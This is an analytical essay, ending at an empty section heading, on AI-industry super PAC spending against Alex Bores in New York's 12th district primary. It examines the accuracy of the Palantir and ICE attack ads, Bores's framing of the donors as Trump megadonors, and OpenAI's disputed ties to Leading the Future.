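By then Think Big had been advertising for months. An early ad said that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", according to WYSU (2026), a public radio station that carried NPR's report on the race. Another accused Bores of getting rich by building technology for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The Ezra Klein Show's *Why Are Palantir and OpenAI Scared of Alex Bores?* (2026) plays a clip that ends with "ICE is powered by Bores's tech", a charge Klein calls largely untrue. Neither quotation names Brockman or OpenAI, as Orlins expected. But her guesses about the wording were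 wrong for these two ads, because the ICE ad was much more specific than the phrases she expected and the RAISE Act ad openly attacked Bores for his work on AI. Some of the later ads may have come closer.

In *Tracking the Flood of AI Political Spending*, an article for The American Prospect, Ryan Cooper (2026) made a similar but more general forecast. He argued that because AI is unpopular, the network's messages would "almost certainly be dishonest" and would attack its opponents over unrelated issues. The ICE ad fits this forecast well, since a group whose founders want lighter rules for AI has no obvious reason to care whether a congressman once worked for an ICE contractor. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, an analysis of more than 300 online video campaigns for the investigative site Bellingcat, Koltai (2026) found similar opportunism elsewhere.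 A Think Big ad in Utah praised a Democrat who "fought back against MAGA", while another ad in the sample promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior".

But Cooper's theory that the network wanted to hide its real objection to Bores doesn't explain why its first ad, about the RAISE Act and the patchwork of state rules, stated that objection openly. Adam Billen of Encode AI, an advocacy group with some funding from AI skeptics, offers an explanation in *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning*. He thinks the network used the first ad to show politicians which kind of behavior gets them into trouble, and the second to show how bad the trouble could be. On his account, the first ad was aimed mainly at other legislators and had to be honest for the warning to work. Billen's explanation covers both ads, which neither Orlins's forecast nor Cooper's theory does. However, he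 opposes the network and has no inside knowledge of its plans.

### How other commentators made the case

Klein also sees the money as a warning. On 21 April, a few weeks before Orlins's post, he told listeners that Brockman was funding a group with enough money to "crush any legislators who cross them". He contrasted this with a statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that it is important for the democratic process to stay "more powerful than companies". Klein's opening argument does not mention the gift to Trump or any lawsuit. He is concerned that elected officials would stop proposing AI laws because they feared the industry's money, which would be just as bad if every donor were a Democrat.

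Klein argues that because Bores is not opposed to AI as such, the industry's attacks on him show that it wants to stop anyone from legislating. That inference is a little hasty, because Bores had written an unusually far-reaching bill and was running for an open seat. The network could have found him an especially tempting target while still accepting other kinds of AI law. Even if the donors did want to frighten legislators, they may not have succeeded. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), published the day after the primary, judged that candidates who favor AI safety rules were "far from silenced" by the results.

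Klein wrongly counts Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, among the network's largest donors, and finds it shameless that he would pay to attack Bores for having worked there. Lonsdale's disclosed donations were a tiny part of the total and went to the Republican affiliate. Crooked Media's *This Candidacy Is a Test Case for AI Regulation* (2026), the description of a podcast episode with Bores, asks why Palantir itself is running ads against him, but Palantir is not among the network's disclosed donors. The same description confusingly calls Leading the Future the "biggest dark money super PAC in the country". Dark money comes from groups that need not name their donors, so the term fits only the network's nonprofit, Build American AI.

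Popular Information made the most careful case about Trump. Its article describes several of the donors as "prominent Trump allies" and credits the gifts to both Brockmans. It also cites Andreessen's and Horowitz's support for Trump in 2024, and reports that Trump had just appointed Andreessen to his council of advisers on science and technology. Unlike the donations, the appointment shows that the relationship ran in both directions. But the article also reports that Trump's allies were annoyed with the AI industry for not spending exclusively on his agenda, which makes it harder to treat the network as an arm of his movement.

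Bores supporters who worried mainly about catastrophe made an argument that fits the RAISE Act better than Orlins's does. They valued the act because it makes companies assess the risk of disasters such as an attack with a biological weapon, and they feared that other politicians would avoid the subject if he lost. Their argument doesn't rely on the Raine case, and it probably has less emotional force for a Manhattan voter because it concerns events that haven't happened.

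On the day of the primary, Janssen (2026) presented a rival to the warning theory in *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*, an article for The New Republic. Some people, she wrote, saw the race as a disagreement within the industry about how to regulate AI or, more cynically, as a fight over which companies would get to influence future laws. A company might profit from rules that it can tolerate and its competitors can't, whereas Klein and Orlins both assume that the donors want as little regulation as possible. Leading the Future told Janssen that "any claim that we oppose regulation is flat wrong" and that it wants a transparent national framework.

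Colin McGlynn, who advises the progressive group Demand Progress on AI policy, told Cooper that the network opposes every specific measure that might go into a national framework, even though it says it supports one.

Demand Progress' *New Website Tracks AI Dark Money Campaign Spending* (2026) announced AI Money Watch, a site that uses FEC filings to show how much Leading the Future spends on each candidate and whom it has endorsed. In it, McGlynn mentions chatbots accused of discouraging users in distress from seeking help, and says that billionaire executives are spending millions to kill any safeguards against this. He makes nearly the same emotional connection as Orlins but avoids her mistake of claiming that the RAISE Act covers such cases.

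AI Money Watch has some weaknesses as a guide to the race. It doesn't track Jobs and Democracy PAC, the Anthropic-linked group that supported Bores. Cooper explains that Demand Progress had limited resources and that Anthropic seemed "at least somewhat less evil", but readers might want to see both sets of figures before judging that for themselves. His article also gives a total of $3.6 million against Bores on a day when Think Big's own report put it at $6.47 million. It says that Representative Ritchie Torres of New York "has taken" $982,688 from the network, which had endorsed him but could only spend independently in his favor.

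The broadest version of the argument came after the primary. In September the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and several individual donors had together given more than $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits ahead of the midterms. It describes an industry that supports friendly candidates "regardless of political affiliation" and drowns out everyone else. It recommends stronger disclosure rules, a stricter test of whether spending is independent, and an end to the legal doctrine that permits unlimited spending. On this view, the money behind Bores is part of the same problem as the money against him. This position is more consistent than the campaign rhetoric, but much less useful to a candidate who benefits from one side of the spending.

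### Three separate claims about the donors

These commentators variously claim that the donors are rich, that they support Trump and that they stand to profit from weak regulation. These claims need different evidence and support different conclusions. An ad by Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC with funding from unions and progressive groups, combined two of these claims when it warned voters about "AI oligarchs and one of Trump's biggest donors", Whitney Curry Wimbish reported in The American Prospect.

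The donors' wealth is the easiest point to establish, at least in the sense that the main donors could give tens of millions of dollars. It supports the Campaign Legal Center's complaint that a few people have vastly more say in elections than everyone else. But it can't explain why these donors opposed Bores, because other rich people with money in AI supported him. Wimbish reports that Chris Larsen, an Anthropic investor, spent $3.5 million to help Bores.

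The Brockmans, Andreessen, Horowitz and Lonsdale are on record as Trump supporters, but Conway is not. In a Democratic primary, that support gives voters a reason to distrust the donors, but it is poor evidence about whether their claims are true or what they want from Congress. A voter who learned only that Brockman had given $25 million to MAGA Inc. could not have confidently guessed his views on state AI laws.

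The claim about profit comes closest to explaining the spending. Brockman runs a leading AI developer with Altman, and the Campaign Legal Center names Andreessen Horowitz among the major investors in the industry. But "weak regulation" can mean several things, including no rules at all, a single national standard, and rules that favor the leading companies. The RAISE Act itself could cost OpenAI very little, since the largest fine is $3 million per violation and the Campaign Legal Center puts the company's value at close to $1 trillion. If the donors were protecting profits, they were probably thinking about the laws that might follow this one. That fits Klein's and Billen's account of a warning better than Orlins's account of a cover-up.

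An interest in the outcome still doesn't prove a motive. Someone who owns part of an AI company may sincerely believe that state regulation would hold back a valuable technology, and people often believe things that are good for their investments. Orlins's last line, about what the money is for, treats the donors' interest as proof of their purpose. The filings show who gave the money and where it went, and the donors' positions give them a reason to want lighter rules, but neither can show that Brockman was thinking about dead teenagers when he gave the money.

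## How Bores and his campaign used the donors as a theme

Bores had been talking about the donors behind Leading the Future for months before Orlins wrote her post, and he claimed less than she did. His point was that very rich people, several of them Trump donors, wanted him to lose, and he could make it without proving what Greg Brockman was thinking. At first he treated their opposition as a joke.

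### Thanking the super PAC

On 17 November 2025, the day Leading the Future named him as its first target, Bores spoke at a workshop on AI and journalism in Washington. He said he didn't enjoy having millions of dollars against him, but he appreciated how openly the group had explained itself. Scola's *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* quotes him as adding, "I just basically forward that to my constituents." That month he told WIRED that he wanted to thank the super PAC for its "partnership" in raising the issue of AI regulation, a remark that City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026) repeated in January.

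Bores admitted to Scola that the announcement had rattled him at first. But his main problem that autumn was obscurity. He was one of more than half a dozen candidates, including a Kennedy and a famous critic of Trump. Reporters had little reason to write about another assemblymember running for Congress, but a threat from the president of OpenAI and one of the best-known venture capital firms was a national story. By May, Chris Coffey, a strategist supporting Lasher, was joking to Politico that he sometimes wondered whether the anti-Bores group was "in cahoots with him". Politico's article, *AI spending reshapes race to replace Jerry Nadler* (2026), called the attacks possibly Bores's greatest asset.

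It is harder to show that the theme raised money. Bores raised $1.2 million on his first day, his best-known fundraising figure, but that was in October, about a month before Leading the Future named him. In the last quarter of 2025 he raised around $420,000 from donors affiliated with AI safety groups and another $364,000 from employees of major AI labs, according to Scola. Many of these people would have known about the RAISE Act anyway, and the quarter includes both his launch and the super PAC's announcement, so the totals can't separate the effects of the two. They also don't show how much came in small donations.

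Supporters used the threat to ask for money. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from the last weeks of the race, quotes the campaign's text about the $10 million pledge, then asks readers to volunteer and to donate up to $3,500, the legal maximum. Such an appeal could reach people across the country who worried about AI but would never otherwise have heard of a Manhattan primary.

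### Bringing in Trump

In his November remarks, Bores discussed why the industry opposed him and did not mention Trump. In late January, he responded to Think Big's second advertisement with a statement about "AI Goliaths" and "AI oligarchs" that also criticized the group's Trump-linked donors. He called the race "ground zero" for a movement against them.

Around the same time, Bores explained to NOTUS why the donors would spend so much. He said the $100 million that Leading the Future planned to spend across the country was "an insane amount", but for these donors it was "just a [venture capital] investment" because "their returns could be trillions". This answered a question that puzzled many voters, and the comparison fit Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm.

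One weakness of the comparison is that a venture investor owns a share of the company's earnings, while lighter federal rules would benefit every AI developer, including those that gave nothing. The trillions would also have to come from the whole industry's future, which no set of congressional races could deliver. Bores's figure was rhetoric, not an estimate, but he was probably right that the donors had a lot to gain relative to what they spent.

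When MAGA Inc.'s filing became public, Bores posted that the backer of the campaign against him was Trump's largest megadonor. That was true of the second half of 2025 but not of any longer period. He was more careful in an interview published on 27 February, Saltonstall (2026), in *Meet the UES Candidate Running to Represent Both the UES and UWS*, where he called Brockman "one of Trump's largest mega-donors" in that half-year. Saltonstall, who writes for the neighborhood news site West Side Rag, had told him that readers were confused by the mailers and advertisements. Bores replied with the fullest version of his story:

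1. Trump's megadonors didn't want any regulation of AI.
2. In exchange for their support, Trump gave them the executive order against state AI laws.
3. Bores got the RAISE Act through anyway.
4. The donors created a super PAC, whose first advertisements were really meant to persuade Governor Hochul not to sign.
5. When she signed, they decided to make an example of him.

Much of this puts events in the wrong order. Leading the Future went public before the Brockmans gave to MAGA Inc. and more than three months before the executive order. It also named Bores as a target before Hochul signed the act and, by his own account, had raised its pledge to $10 million by then. His claim about the first advertisement is more plausible, since the ad appeared while Hochul was still deciding whether to sign.

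No public proof supports the claim of an exchange. The donors gave money and Trump later signed an order they wanted, but House Republicans had tried to block state AI laws months before the Brockmans gave anything. Trump might well have signed the order without the gift.

Bores used the donors to set himself apart in a race where every candidate was promising to fight Trump. He ended his explanation by saying, "I am the only one that Trump mega-donors are fighting back against." He was offering the donors' opposition to him as evidence that his opposition to Trump meant more than his rivals' did.

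The line was accurate about Think Big, which opposed no other candidate. But it suggested to voters that the donors were punishing Bores for standing up to Trump, when in fact they objected to his AI law and did not oppose three rivals who criticized Trump just as loudly.

### The Palantir advertisements

Think Big's second advertisement, a 30-second spot released six weeks after the first, was the hardest test of Bores's donor theme. It came out while ICE raids were leading the news and soon after federal agents had killed two people in Minneapolis. Explaining the choice of subject, Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, told Scola that Palantir was going to be "a potent issue" in a Democratic primary and that the network would run whatever campaign was most effective.

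City & State's *Alex Bores' work at Palantir complicates his anti-ICE stance* (2026) found that Bores started at Palantir as a data scientist and had become one of the leaders of its federal business by the time he resigned in March 2019. He worked on contracts with the Department of Justice and Veterans Affairs, among others. ICE was already a Palantir customer when he arrived, but he says he never worked on the ICE contract.

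Set beside that record, the claims in the advertisement hold up unevenly:

| Think Big's claim | What the evidence supports |
| --- | --- |
| He made hundreds of thousands of dollars | Plausible for more than four years' pay. In January Vlasto was still calling on him to disclose the amount. |
| He built and sold technology for ICE | Bores denies it. City & State established that his time at Palantir overlapped with the ICE contract, not that he worked on it. |
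| He enabled ICE and powered deportations | True only in the loose sense that he helped to run the federal business of a company that also served ICE. |
| He is running from his past | Weak. He made his resignation from Palantir part of his campaign message. |
| "ICE is powered by Bores's tech" | His name is on a 2018 patent for a database system. His campaign says the Justice Department used the software to read banks' loan records and ICE did not use it. |

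Bores gave his most detailed answer in April on The Ezra Klein Show. He had led Palantir's project at the Justice Department. The contract limited the work to three types of case, which both sides had to agree on. After Trump took office in 2017, Bores asked the department's new leaders for their priorities, and they named the opioid epidemic, violent crime and civil immigration. Bores says he agreed to work on opioids, and on violent crime as long as it wasn't a "dog whistle", but refused to work on immigration.

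The ICE contract was a separate project. As Bores describes it, Palantir had originally worked with Homeland Security Investigations, the part of ICE that pursued human and drug trafficking. Under Trump, the part that carries out deportations wanted to use the software too. Employees asked the company to write a ban on that use into the contract. When executives made clear they would renew the contract without the ban, he says, he made plans to quit.

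This specific account contradicts the central charge, but nearly all of it comes from Bores and his staff. The best outside support is from Fast Company, which interviewed two current and three former Palantir employees. According to *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center of the AI Storm* (Nichols, 2026), all five saw the advertisements as opportunistic, and some thought they misrepresented Bores's record. These employees aren't neutral either, because they were discussing a former colleague and their current or former employer.

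Bores's account of why he left Palantir is less well supported than his account of what he did. In 2022 he said he quit "when they made the decision to renew" the contract without his safeguards. City & State points out that the renewal came in August 2019, five months after he left. His spokesperson, Alyssa Cass, said he had expected the renewal. She also said he gave up an offer of stock options and declined to sign a nondisclosure agreement. By the time he left, people inside and outside Palantir had been objecting to the ICE work for about two years, and he had another job lined up. He didn't describe any internal objection beyond conversations with colleagues.

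Bloomberg Law's *NY Congressional Candidate Faced Palantir Sexual Comments Claim* (2026), published on 13 February, challenged Bores's explanation for leaving Palantir. According to Klein's summary, the company's human resources department had warned Bores about sexually explicit comments five days before he left, and in his exit interview he had blamed burnout and too much travel. Bores told Klein that he had only repeated an odd story from a client's presentation about how people use tissues, and that human resources spoke to him once and the matter ended there. He had begun interviewing for other jobs months earlier. He also said the Bloomberg reporter told him that she didn't have the exit interview notes and that Palantir executives had described them to her.

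None of this settles why Bores left, since people often leave a job for several reasons and mention only the least awkward one. In May, Think Big switched to this more modest point in a new advertisement that questioned his real reason for leaving. It was a better attack than the claim about building technology for ICE, because Bores couldn't disprove it by pointing to a contract.

Think Big could also have made a damaging advertisement without exaggerating. Many voters in the district would have disliked that Bores spent more than four years at an ICE contractor, including two years of public controversy over that contract, and rose to help lead its government business.

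### The legal demand and the reply about Lonsdale

Bores's campaign responded to the January advertisement by sending a cease-and-desist letter to Think Big and the television stations running it. The campaign accused the group of "false and defamatory statements" that it said injured his "personal and professional standing" as well as his campaign. It also complained that Think Big had bought the airtime too late on a Friday for stations to pull the advertisement over the weekend. Stations must carry a candidate's own advertisements uncensored but can refuse a super PAC's, so writing to them had some practical purpose.

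Think Big kept running the advertisement. Vlasto called Bores a hypocrite and demanded that he publish details of all his work for Palantir, including which products he had worked on and whether ICE had used them. Campaign consultants told City & State that such letters aren't unusual, though campaigns don't send one for every negative advertisement. A letter also gives reporters a reason to write that the candidate disputes the claim, which is probably more useful during a campaign than a lawsuit that would outlast it.

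Bores's most effective answer was to criticize Joe Lonsdale, the Palantir co-founder who backed Leading the Future, rather than discuss his own record. In a remark to Fast Company that Developments Today quotes, Bores said Palantir's co-founder had "started a Super PAC that is lying to New Yorkers" about Bores's work at the company. He made the same argument to Klein, and a Fast Company headline noted the irony of a Palantir co-founder backing attacks on Bores's work at Palantir.

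The reply is partly wrong. Lonsdale wasn't the network's main organizer, and Vlasto pointed out in January that he had given to its Republican affiliate. City & State called this a "technical distinction" that might not soften the charge of hypocrisy. That is fair, since the affiliates share leaders. But supporters exaggerated the story when they retold it. The Effective Altruism Forum post says that "a PAC sponsored by Palantir" was attacking Bores, although Palantir isn't among the disclosed donors.

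Even if Lonsdale had paid for all the airtime, his hypocrisy in profiting from ICE contracts wouldn't show that the advertisement's claim about Bores's work on them was false. His involvement does show that the network wasn't raising the issue out of concern for immigrants, which gives voters who know about it good reason to check the claim before believing it. That check has to rest on the contracts and on what Bores's colleagues remember.

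Two readers had this argument in the comments under Saltonstall's interview. One wrote that he wouldn't vote for someone who had worked on "Peter Thiel's panopticon", a reference to another Palantir co-founder. The second responded by listing Leading the Future's donors. "Bores still chose to work for Palantir," the first replied. The second ended with "Palantir and OpenAI thank you for your vote!", again without addressing Bores's choice to work there.

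Bores could also be attacked over his own donors. In early February, Leading the Future released a social media ad about Palantir employees who had donated to his campaign. When someone asked about those donations in October, Bores had published his own count, which was $15,200 on his first day, a little over 1% of the total. The sum is small, but making an issue of one Palantir co-founder's money will make it harder for him to dismiss questions about donations from the company's employees.

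In TechCrunch's *AI companies are spending millions to thwart this former tech exec's Congressional bid*, Bores said, "I quit Palantir specifically over its work with ICE in 2019," and went straight on to the $10 million pledge and the donors' "quest for unbridled control over the American worker". Listeners who accepted what he said about the donors had less reason to ask about his departure from Palantir.

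### Whether the advertisements avoided AI

Before the attacks began, Bores predicted that they would have little to do with their real cause. "I'm sure they won't come after me on AI," he told Scola over the winter, "because they're in the wrong." He was thinking of polls that showed broad support for AI safety rules.

The Brennan Center later found much the same pattern on both sides. In the center's *Money in Politics Roundup* of 9 June, Petry (2026) wrote that "dueling super PACs bankrolled by AI" had spent heavily in the race on immigration, health care and other heated subjects, "but not AI or tech". He treats this as a transparency problem. Voters can look up who paid for an advertisement, but an advertisement about deportations won't show them what its sponsor wants.

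That description fits the middle of the campaign better than its beginning or end. Think Big's first advertisement, a 42-second spot about the RAISE Act, showed Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency executive and former donor to AI safety causes, in an orange jumpsuit that Vlasto said he had added himself. By June Think Big was arguing that AI companies and their investors had bought Bores. On the other side, the pro-regulation network Public First focused on the donors in a February advertisement that warned of "right-wing billionaires" trying to buy the seat.

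The finding still gave Bores's supporters good reason to discount the ICE advertisement, since its sponsors had clearly chosen the subject for its effect. But Petry's criticism also applies to the groups that supported Bores, and his campaign said little about that.

### Ridicule and a challenge to debate

By spring the campaign was telling voters to laugh at the advertisements. *Consider supporting Alex Bores* quotes a long passage in which the campaign calls them "one of the most politically inept advertising campaigns in recent memory". The campaign said that Think Big had tested phrases such as "effective accelerationism" on Democrats on the Upper East Side and had mailed complaints from "the absolute deepest crevices of tech Twitter" to people who had never heard the word "doomer", a term for those who fear that AI will end in disaster.

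The campaign also mocked Think Big for accusing Bores, who wrote an AI safety law, of secretly working for the AI industry. The joke made the accusation sound absurd, but it didn't explain the AI money that was supporting him.

Cass used the same tone in May, after Vlasto told Politico that anyone who thought they were taking on billionaires by backing Bores was "either foolish or needs to do a quick Google search". She answered that "the AI Super PAC run by Trump's megadonors" was now claiming that teachers, union workers and LGBTQ+ advocates had somehow been tricked, and added, "It sounds like their AI models might be having hallucinations again." Her paraphrase was close to what Vlasto had said. He also complained that Bores and his supporters were nervous about "anything that pierces the veneer that he is a victim".

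The same month, Bores challenged Leading the Future to an in-person debate. He let the group choose the moderator and its own representative, and asked only that it commit before the 23 June primary. Nguyen (2026) put the chance of a debate at "slim to none" in *Anthropic and OpenAI take their beef to the midterm elections*. Leading the Future declined to comment.

A super PAC isn't on the ballot and gains nothing by sending someone to be questioned on television, so Bores could expect a refusal and risked little by issuing the challenge. It got the donors' names into another news story, since he called the group "the Marc Andreessen-Greg Brockman-Joe Lonsdale-backed Leading the Future super PAC". It also presented the race as Bores against the super PAC, which suited him much better than a contest with Lasher, who had also supported the RAISE Act.

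The campaign's website used the theme more explicitly on one page than on another. Nichols reports that one page displayed a New York Times headline describing Bores as "A Congressional Candidate Feared by the Tech Oligarchs". Another, with messaging instructions, described him as a lawmaker who had "stood up to powerful interests", and said that "Seniors, Women over the age of 55 and progressive voters" in particular should see this. Campaigns publish pages like this partly because friendly super PACs can read them without private coordination. The sentence Politico quoted from the instructions mentions neither AI nor Trump. The campaign may have thought that older voters would care more about his independence than about donors such as Greg Brockman.

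### The June debate

Other Democrats first challenged the theme at length in a televised debate on 4 June. Lasher used his answer to the opening question, about protecting jobs from AI, to say that Bores was telling voters "half the story", because he talked about the AI company spending against him and left out the AI and cryptocurrency money spent for him. Schlossberg said much the same.

Bores answered his critics as if they were Republicans. *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway's ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist debated* (Izaguirre, 2026) quotes him as saying, "The Trump disinformation is coming from inside the party." This was the weakest use of the theme in the campaign, because Lasher was describing real spending, even though Trump's donors mentioned it too.

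In the commercial break that followed, three of the five commercials were about Bores. In the first, Think Big claimed that corporate interests had "bought and sold" him. The next supported him and used a robotic voice to play the super PAC, "funded by Trump's megadonors" and built to ruin him. Izaguirre doesn't identify its sponsor. When the debate resumed, Bores contrasted himself with the man in the attack advertisements and said, "I am terrifying to Trump's megadonors and apparently to my opponents as well."

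Bores also replied, more seriously, that OpenAI would be thrilled if any of his opponents won, according to City & State's *AI and crypto take center stage at NY-12 debate* (2026). The network's spending fits that claim, since it opposed only him. But the practical difference between Bores and Lasher on AI may have been small. Brad Carson, who runs Public First and was spending millions to help Bores, told the Associated Press that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that "we win either way", in a story published by Newsday (2026).

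Schlossberg put the objection most bluntly at another point in the debates, when he said Bores was in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic and "it has nothing to do with standing up to Trump's mega donors". Bores changed his emphasis in a statement for the same story. He said the race had begun with "AI megadonors pledging $10 million to stop me", without naming Trump, and that the fight was between two ideologies rather than two companies. This was closer to the facts than the account he had given West Side Rag in February, but it probably appealed less to Democrats who were mainly angry at Trump.

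### Roosevelt and the "credential"

A week before the primary, Bores named the main donors in The Nation, a left-wing magazine, and argued that a campaign like his could unite Democrats "against a common enemy". He recalled Franklin Roosevelt telling a crowd at Madison Square Garden in 1936 that he welcomed the unanimous hatred of his wealthy opponents. Bores called the super PAC's spending "a credential" because, he said, "something real is on the line" when concentrated wealth opposes a candidate.

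Leading the Future had studied Bores's record and decided that stopping him was worth millions of dollars, which is decent evidence that people in the industry expected him to be effective. It is much weaker evidence that his policies are good, because an industry will also spend money to stop bad regulation. If hostility from rich people counts in a candidate's favor, their support should presumably count against him, as Lasher argued.

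Roosevelt was also in a far stronger position. He was a sitting president who had already fought his opponents over major laws, and three days after that speech he won 46 of the 48 states. Bores had one state law, which Hochul had narrowed, and he was in a close race with a colleague who had voted for it.

Three days after the article appeared, The Nation published Nichols's interview with Bores, who said voters should choose their own representatives without instructions from "the establishment" or "a bunch of Trump mega donors". Given the endorsements that Lasher, his Democratic rival, had received, "the establishment" clearly meant Lasher's supporters, whom Bores was grouping with the super PAC.

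## Whether "Trump money" describes Leading the Future fairly

Bores's spokesperson called Leading the Future "the AI Super PAC run by Trump's megadonors", and his supporters used many shorter versions of the phrase. In reply, Greg Brockman, one of the donors, said his giving wasn't political, OpenAI said Leading the Future had nothing to do with the company, and the group's leaders said they worked with both parties.

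### Brockman's reasons for giving

Brockman explained his donations to WIRED in February 2026. In a passage that Obsolete quotes, WIRED's reporter wrote that Brockman saw them as serving OpenAI's mission, which the reporter described as developing highly capable AI and distributing its benefits to all of humanity. Gizmodo's hostile account of the interview, *OpenAI President Defends Trump Donations, Refuses to Comment on ICE*, adds that he sees himself as an apolitical founder and was spending more on politics because the public was turning against AI. When WIRED asked him about the federal agents who had killed two people in Minneapolis that January, he declined to comment directly and said that AI was "a uniting technology".

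These reasons fit the gift to Leading the Future well enough, but fit the gift to MAGA Inc. much less well. MAGA Inc. has no separate AI program, so a donor can't fund Trump's AI policy without also funding his immigration policy. Giving to MAGA Inc. was also an odd way to deal with AI's unpopularity. Gizmodo cites a Pew poll in which 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high, and a link to a president with a 36% approval rating was unlikely to reassure them.

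OpenAI's business gave Brockman a more practical reason to want the president's goodwill. He leads the company's data center program, to which it had committed roughly $1.4 trillion by November 2025, according to Fortune (2025). A program of that size depends on federal decisions about energy, chips and trade. The Decoder suggested that donors like Brockman may hope for access to the administration or influence over its policies. No public evidence shows that he asked for anything. But a business motive would make his two claims consistent, because a man with no interest in parties might still give $25 million to whoever was in power. It would also fit his only earlier federal gift of any note, $2,700 to Hillary Clinton.

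If this is right, the label "Trump donor" is accurate about Brockman's donation but is little evidence of his beliefs. That is enough for Bores's purposes, because a voter who disliked what MAGA Inc. would do with $25 million had no reason to care whether Brockman gave it out of conviction.

### OpenAI's effort to separate itself

The gifts also caused trouble inside OpenAI. In May 2026, employees pressed Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, to clarify its relationship with the super PAC, at a meeting that one employee described to Transformer as tense (*OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*). On 28 May, Brockman said publicly that the money had come from him and his wife, not the company, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting*. Four days later, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief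 strategy officer, previewed a fuller statement for staff, according to internal Slack messages reported in Lovely (2026), *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*.

OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it had given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign. It called the Brockmans' support personal, and said it neither directed Leading the Future nor had "visibility into their operations". It added, "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views."

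Some employees welcomed this. Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher, noted that they could now show the post to congressional staff. About ten days later Brockman said in the Slack message that he had no plans to give more. Stan quotes him as feeling "terrible" that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here". The primary was then less than two weeks away, and his decision didn't affect it because Think Big already had the money it needed. Voters couldn't have considered his decision either, since the New York Times first reported it on 30 September. In July some of the company's staff announced a joint gift of over $200,000 to Guardrails Alliance, which had run ads attacking the same donors.

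The filings list no gift from OpenAI itself, which supports the company's narrowest claim. Its other executives gave far less than Brockman. Gizmodo found that chief executive Sam Altman's largest contributions in 2025 were $7,000 and $6,600 to Democratic committees, although he had earlier given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund.

Leading the Future's network has given conflicting accounts of whether OpenAI funds it. On 3 May Nathan Leamer, who runs the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, told Transformer by text message that four separate entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say" but deal directly with the network's two leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto. Leading the Future replied that no part of the network had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI's spokesperson said neither the company nor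 the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI.

Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" to mean Brockman. If so, the company would not have lied, but a senior figure in the network would be ignoring the distinction that OpenAI asks everyone else to make. Outsiders can't check, because Build American AI doesn't disclose its donors. The denial on behalf of the Brockmans is also narrower than it sounds, because Leading the Future gave Build American AI $500,000 in October 2025, when the couple had supplied half of the super PAC's contributions.

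The Tech Oversight Project called OpenAI's statement a lie. Its director, Sacha Haworth, argued that a network "conceived by its political strategist", which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then paid for and launched, must be doing the company's bidding. She called OpenAI and the network "two sides of the same coin". Her argument goes further than the evidence. A president's gift doesn't commit his company, and the firm of Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had given twice as much as the Brockmans. But Haworth is right that acting in a "personal capacity" does little to separate Brockman from OpenAI when he is its president and explains his gifts by its mission. OpenAI can also claim to have no visibility into the network only by leaving out what Brockman knows.

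Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, made a more modest point in a post that Obsolete quotes. He said congressional offices routinely describe Leading the Future's goals as what "OpenAI wants", because OpenAI's top executives fund the super PAC. If so, OpenAI gets some of the super PAC's influence even if it doesn't seek it. Teddy Schleifer of the New York Times said an executive's personal donation lets a company "have it both ways", because the company can claim or disown the gift as it suits.

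### What Chris Lehane did

Much of the case for calling the network OpenAI's rests on Lehane, a longtime political strategist who organized the cryptocurrency super PAC effort that Leading the Future copied. These parts of his role have good support:

- Lehane, Brockman and Collin McCune, Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, took part in the first conversations in 2025 about the need to shape policies friendly to the industry. Obsolete takes this from the Wall Street Journal.
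- Lehane helped to set the network up, according to WIRED. Transformer describes him as one of a group who gave advice on creating the super PACs and the nonprofit.
- OpenAI's spokesperson accepts that he "was consulted when the PAC was getting stood up".
- By his own account he advised Brockman on political spending only "in a very general way".

Lehane says he is not involved in the network's daily decisions and has given it no feedback since the launch. But he has complained about it to reporters, telling one outlet that OpenAI wasn't "so much into the tactics".

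People in AI policy circles believe that Lehane also chose Vlasto to co-lead the network. Transformer asked OpenAI and Leading the Future about this, and neither denied it. The story is plausible, since Vlasto was the spokesman for Fairshake, the crypto super PAC, but the lack of a denial is weak evidence. Nobody has published evidence that Lehane helped choose Bores as a target or approve an advertisement.

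Critics often claim more than this. The Tech Oversight Project calls Leading the Future the "brainchild" of Lehane, though McCune was also in the first conversations and his firm became the largest donor. Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, says setting up the super PAC was one of Lehane's first acts at OpenAI. But he joined in August 2024, according to the Substack essay *The Influence Machine*, and the network launched a year later.

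The network's policy changes are more interesting evidence of OpenAI's influence. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI dropped its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability and endorsed a much stricter bill, SB 315. It also said that SB 315, the RAISE Act and California's law could set the standard for federal rules. Build American AI then endorsed SB 315 too, though it criticized the bill's requirement for outside audits. Around the time of the primary, Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act while its affiliate was spending millions to defeat Bores, who wrote it.

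Another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz had opposed both of those state laws. So the network moved toward OpenAI's position and away from that of Andreessen Horowitz, which had given it two-thirds of its money. Transformer treats this as a sign of pressure to please both donors. The move could also have been tactical, because the RAISE Act was popular with the Democrats Think Big was trying to reach, and endorsing it made the attack on Bores look less like an attack on AI safety.

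### Money for Democrats and for Republicans

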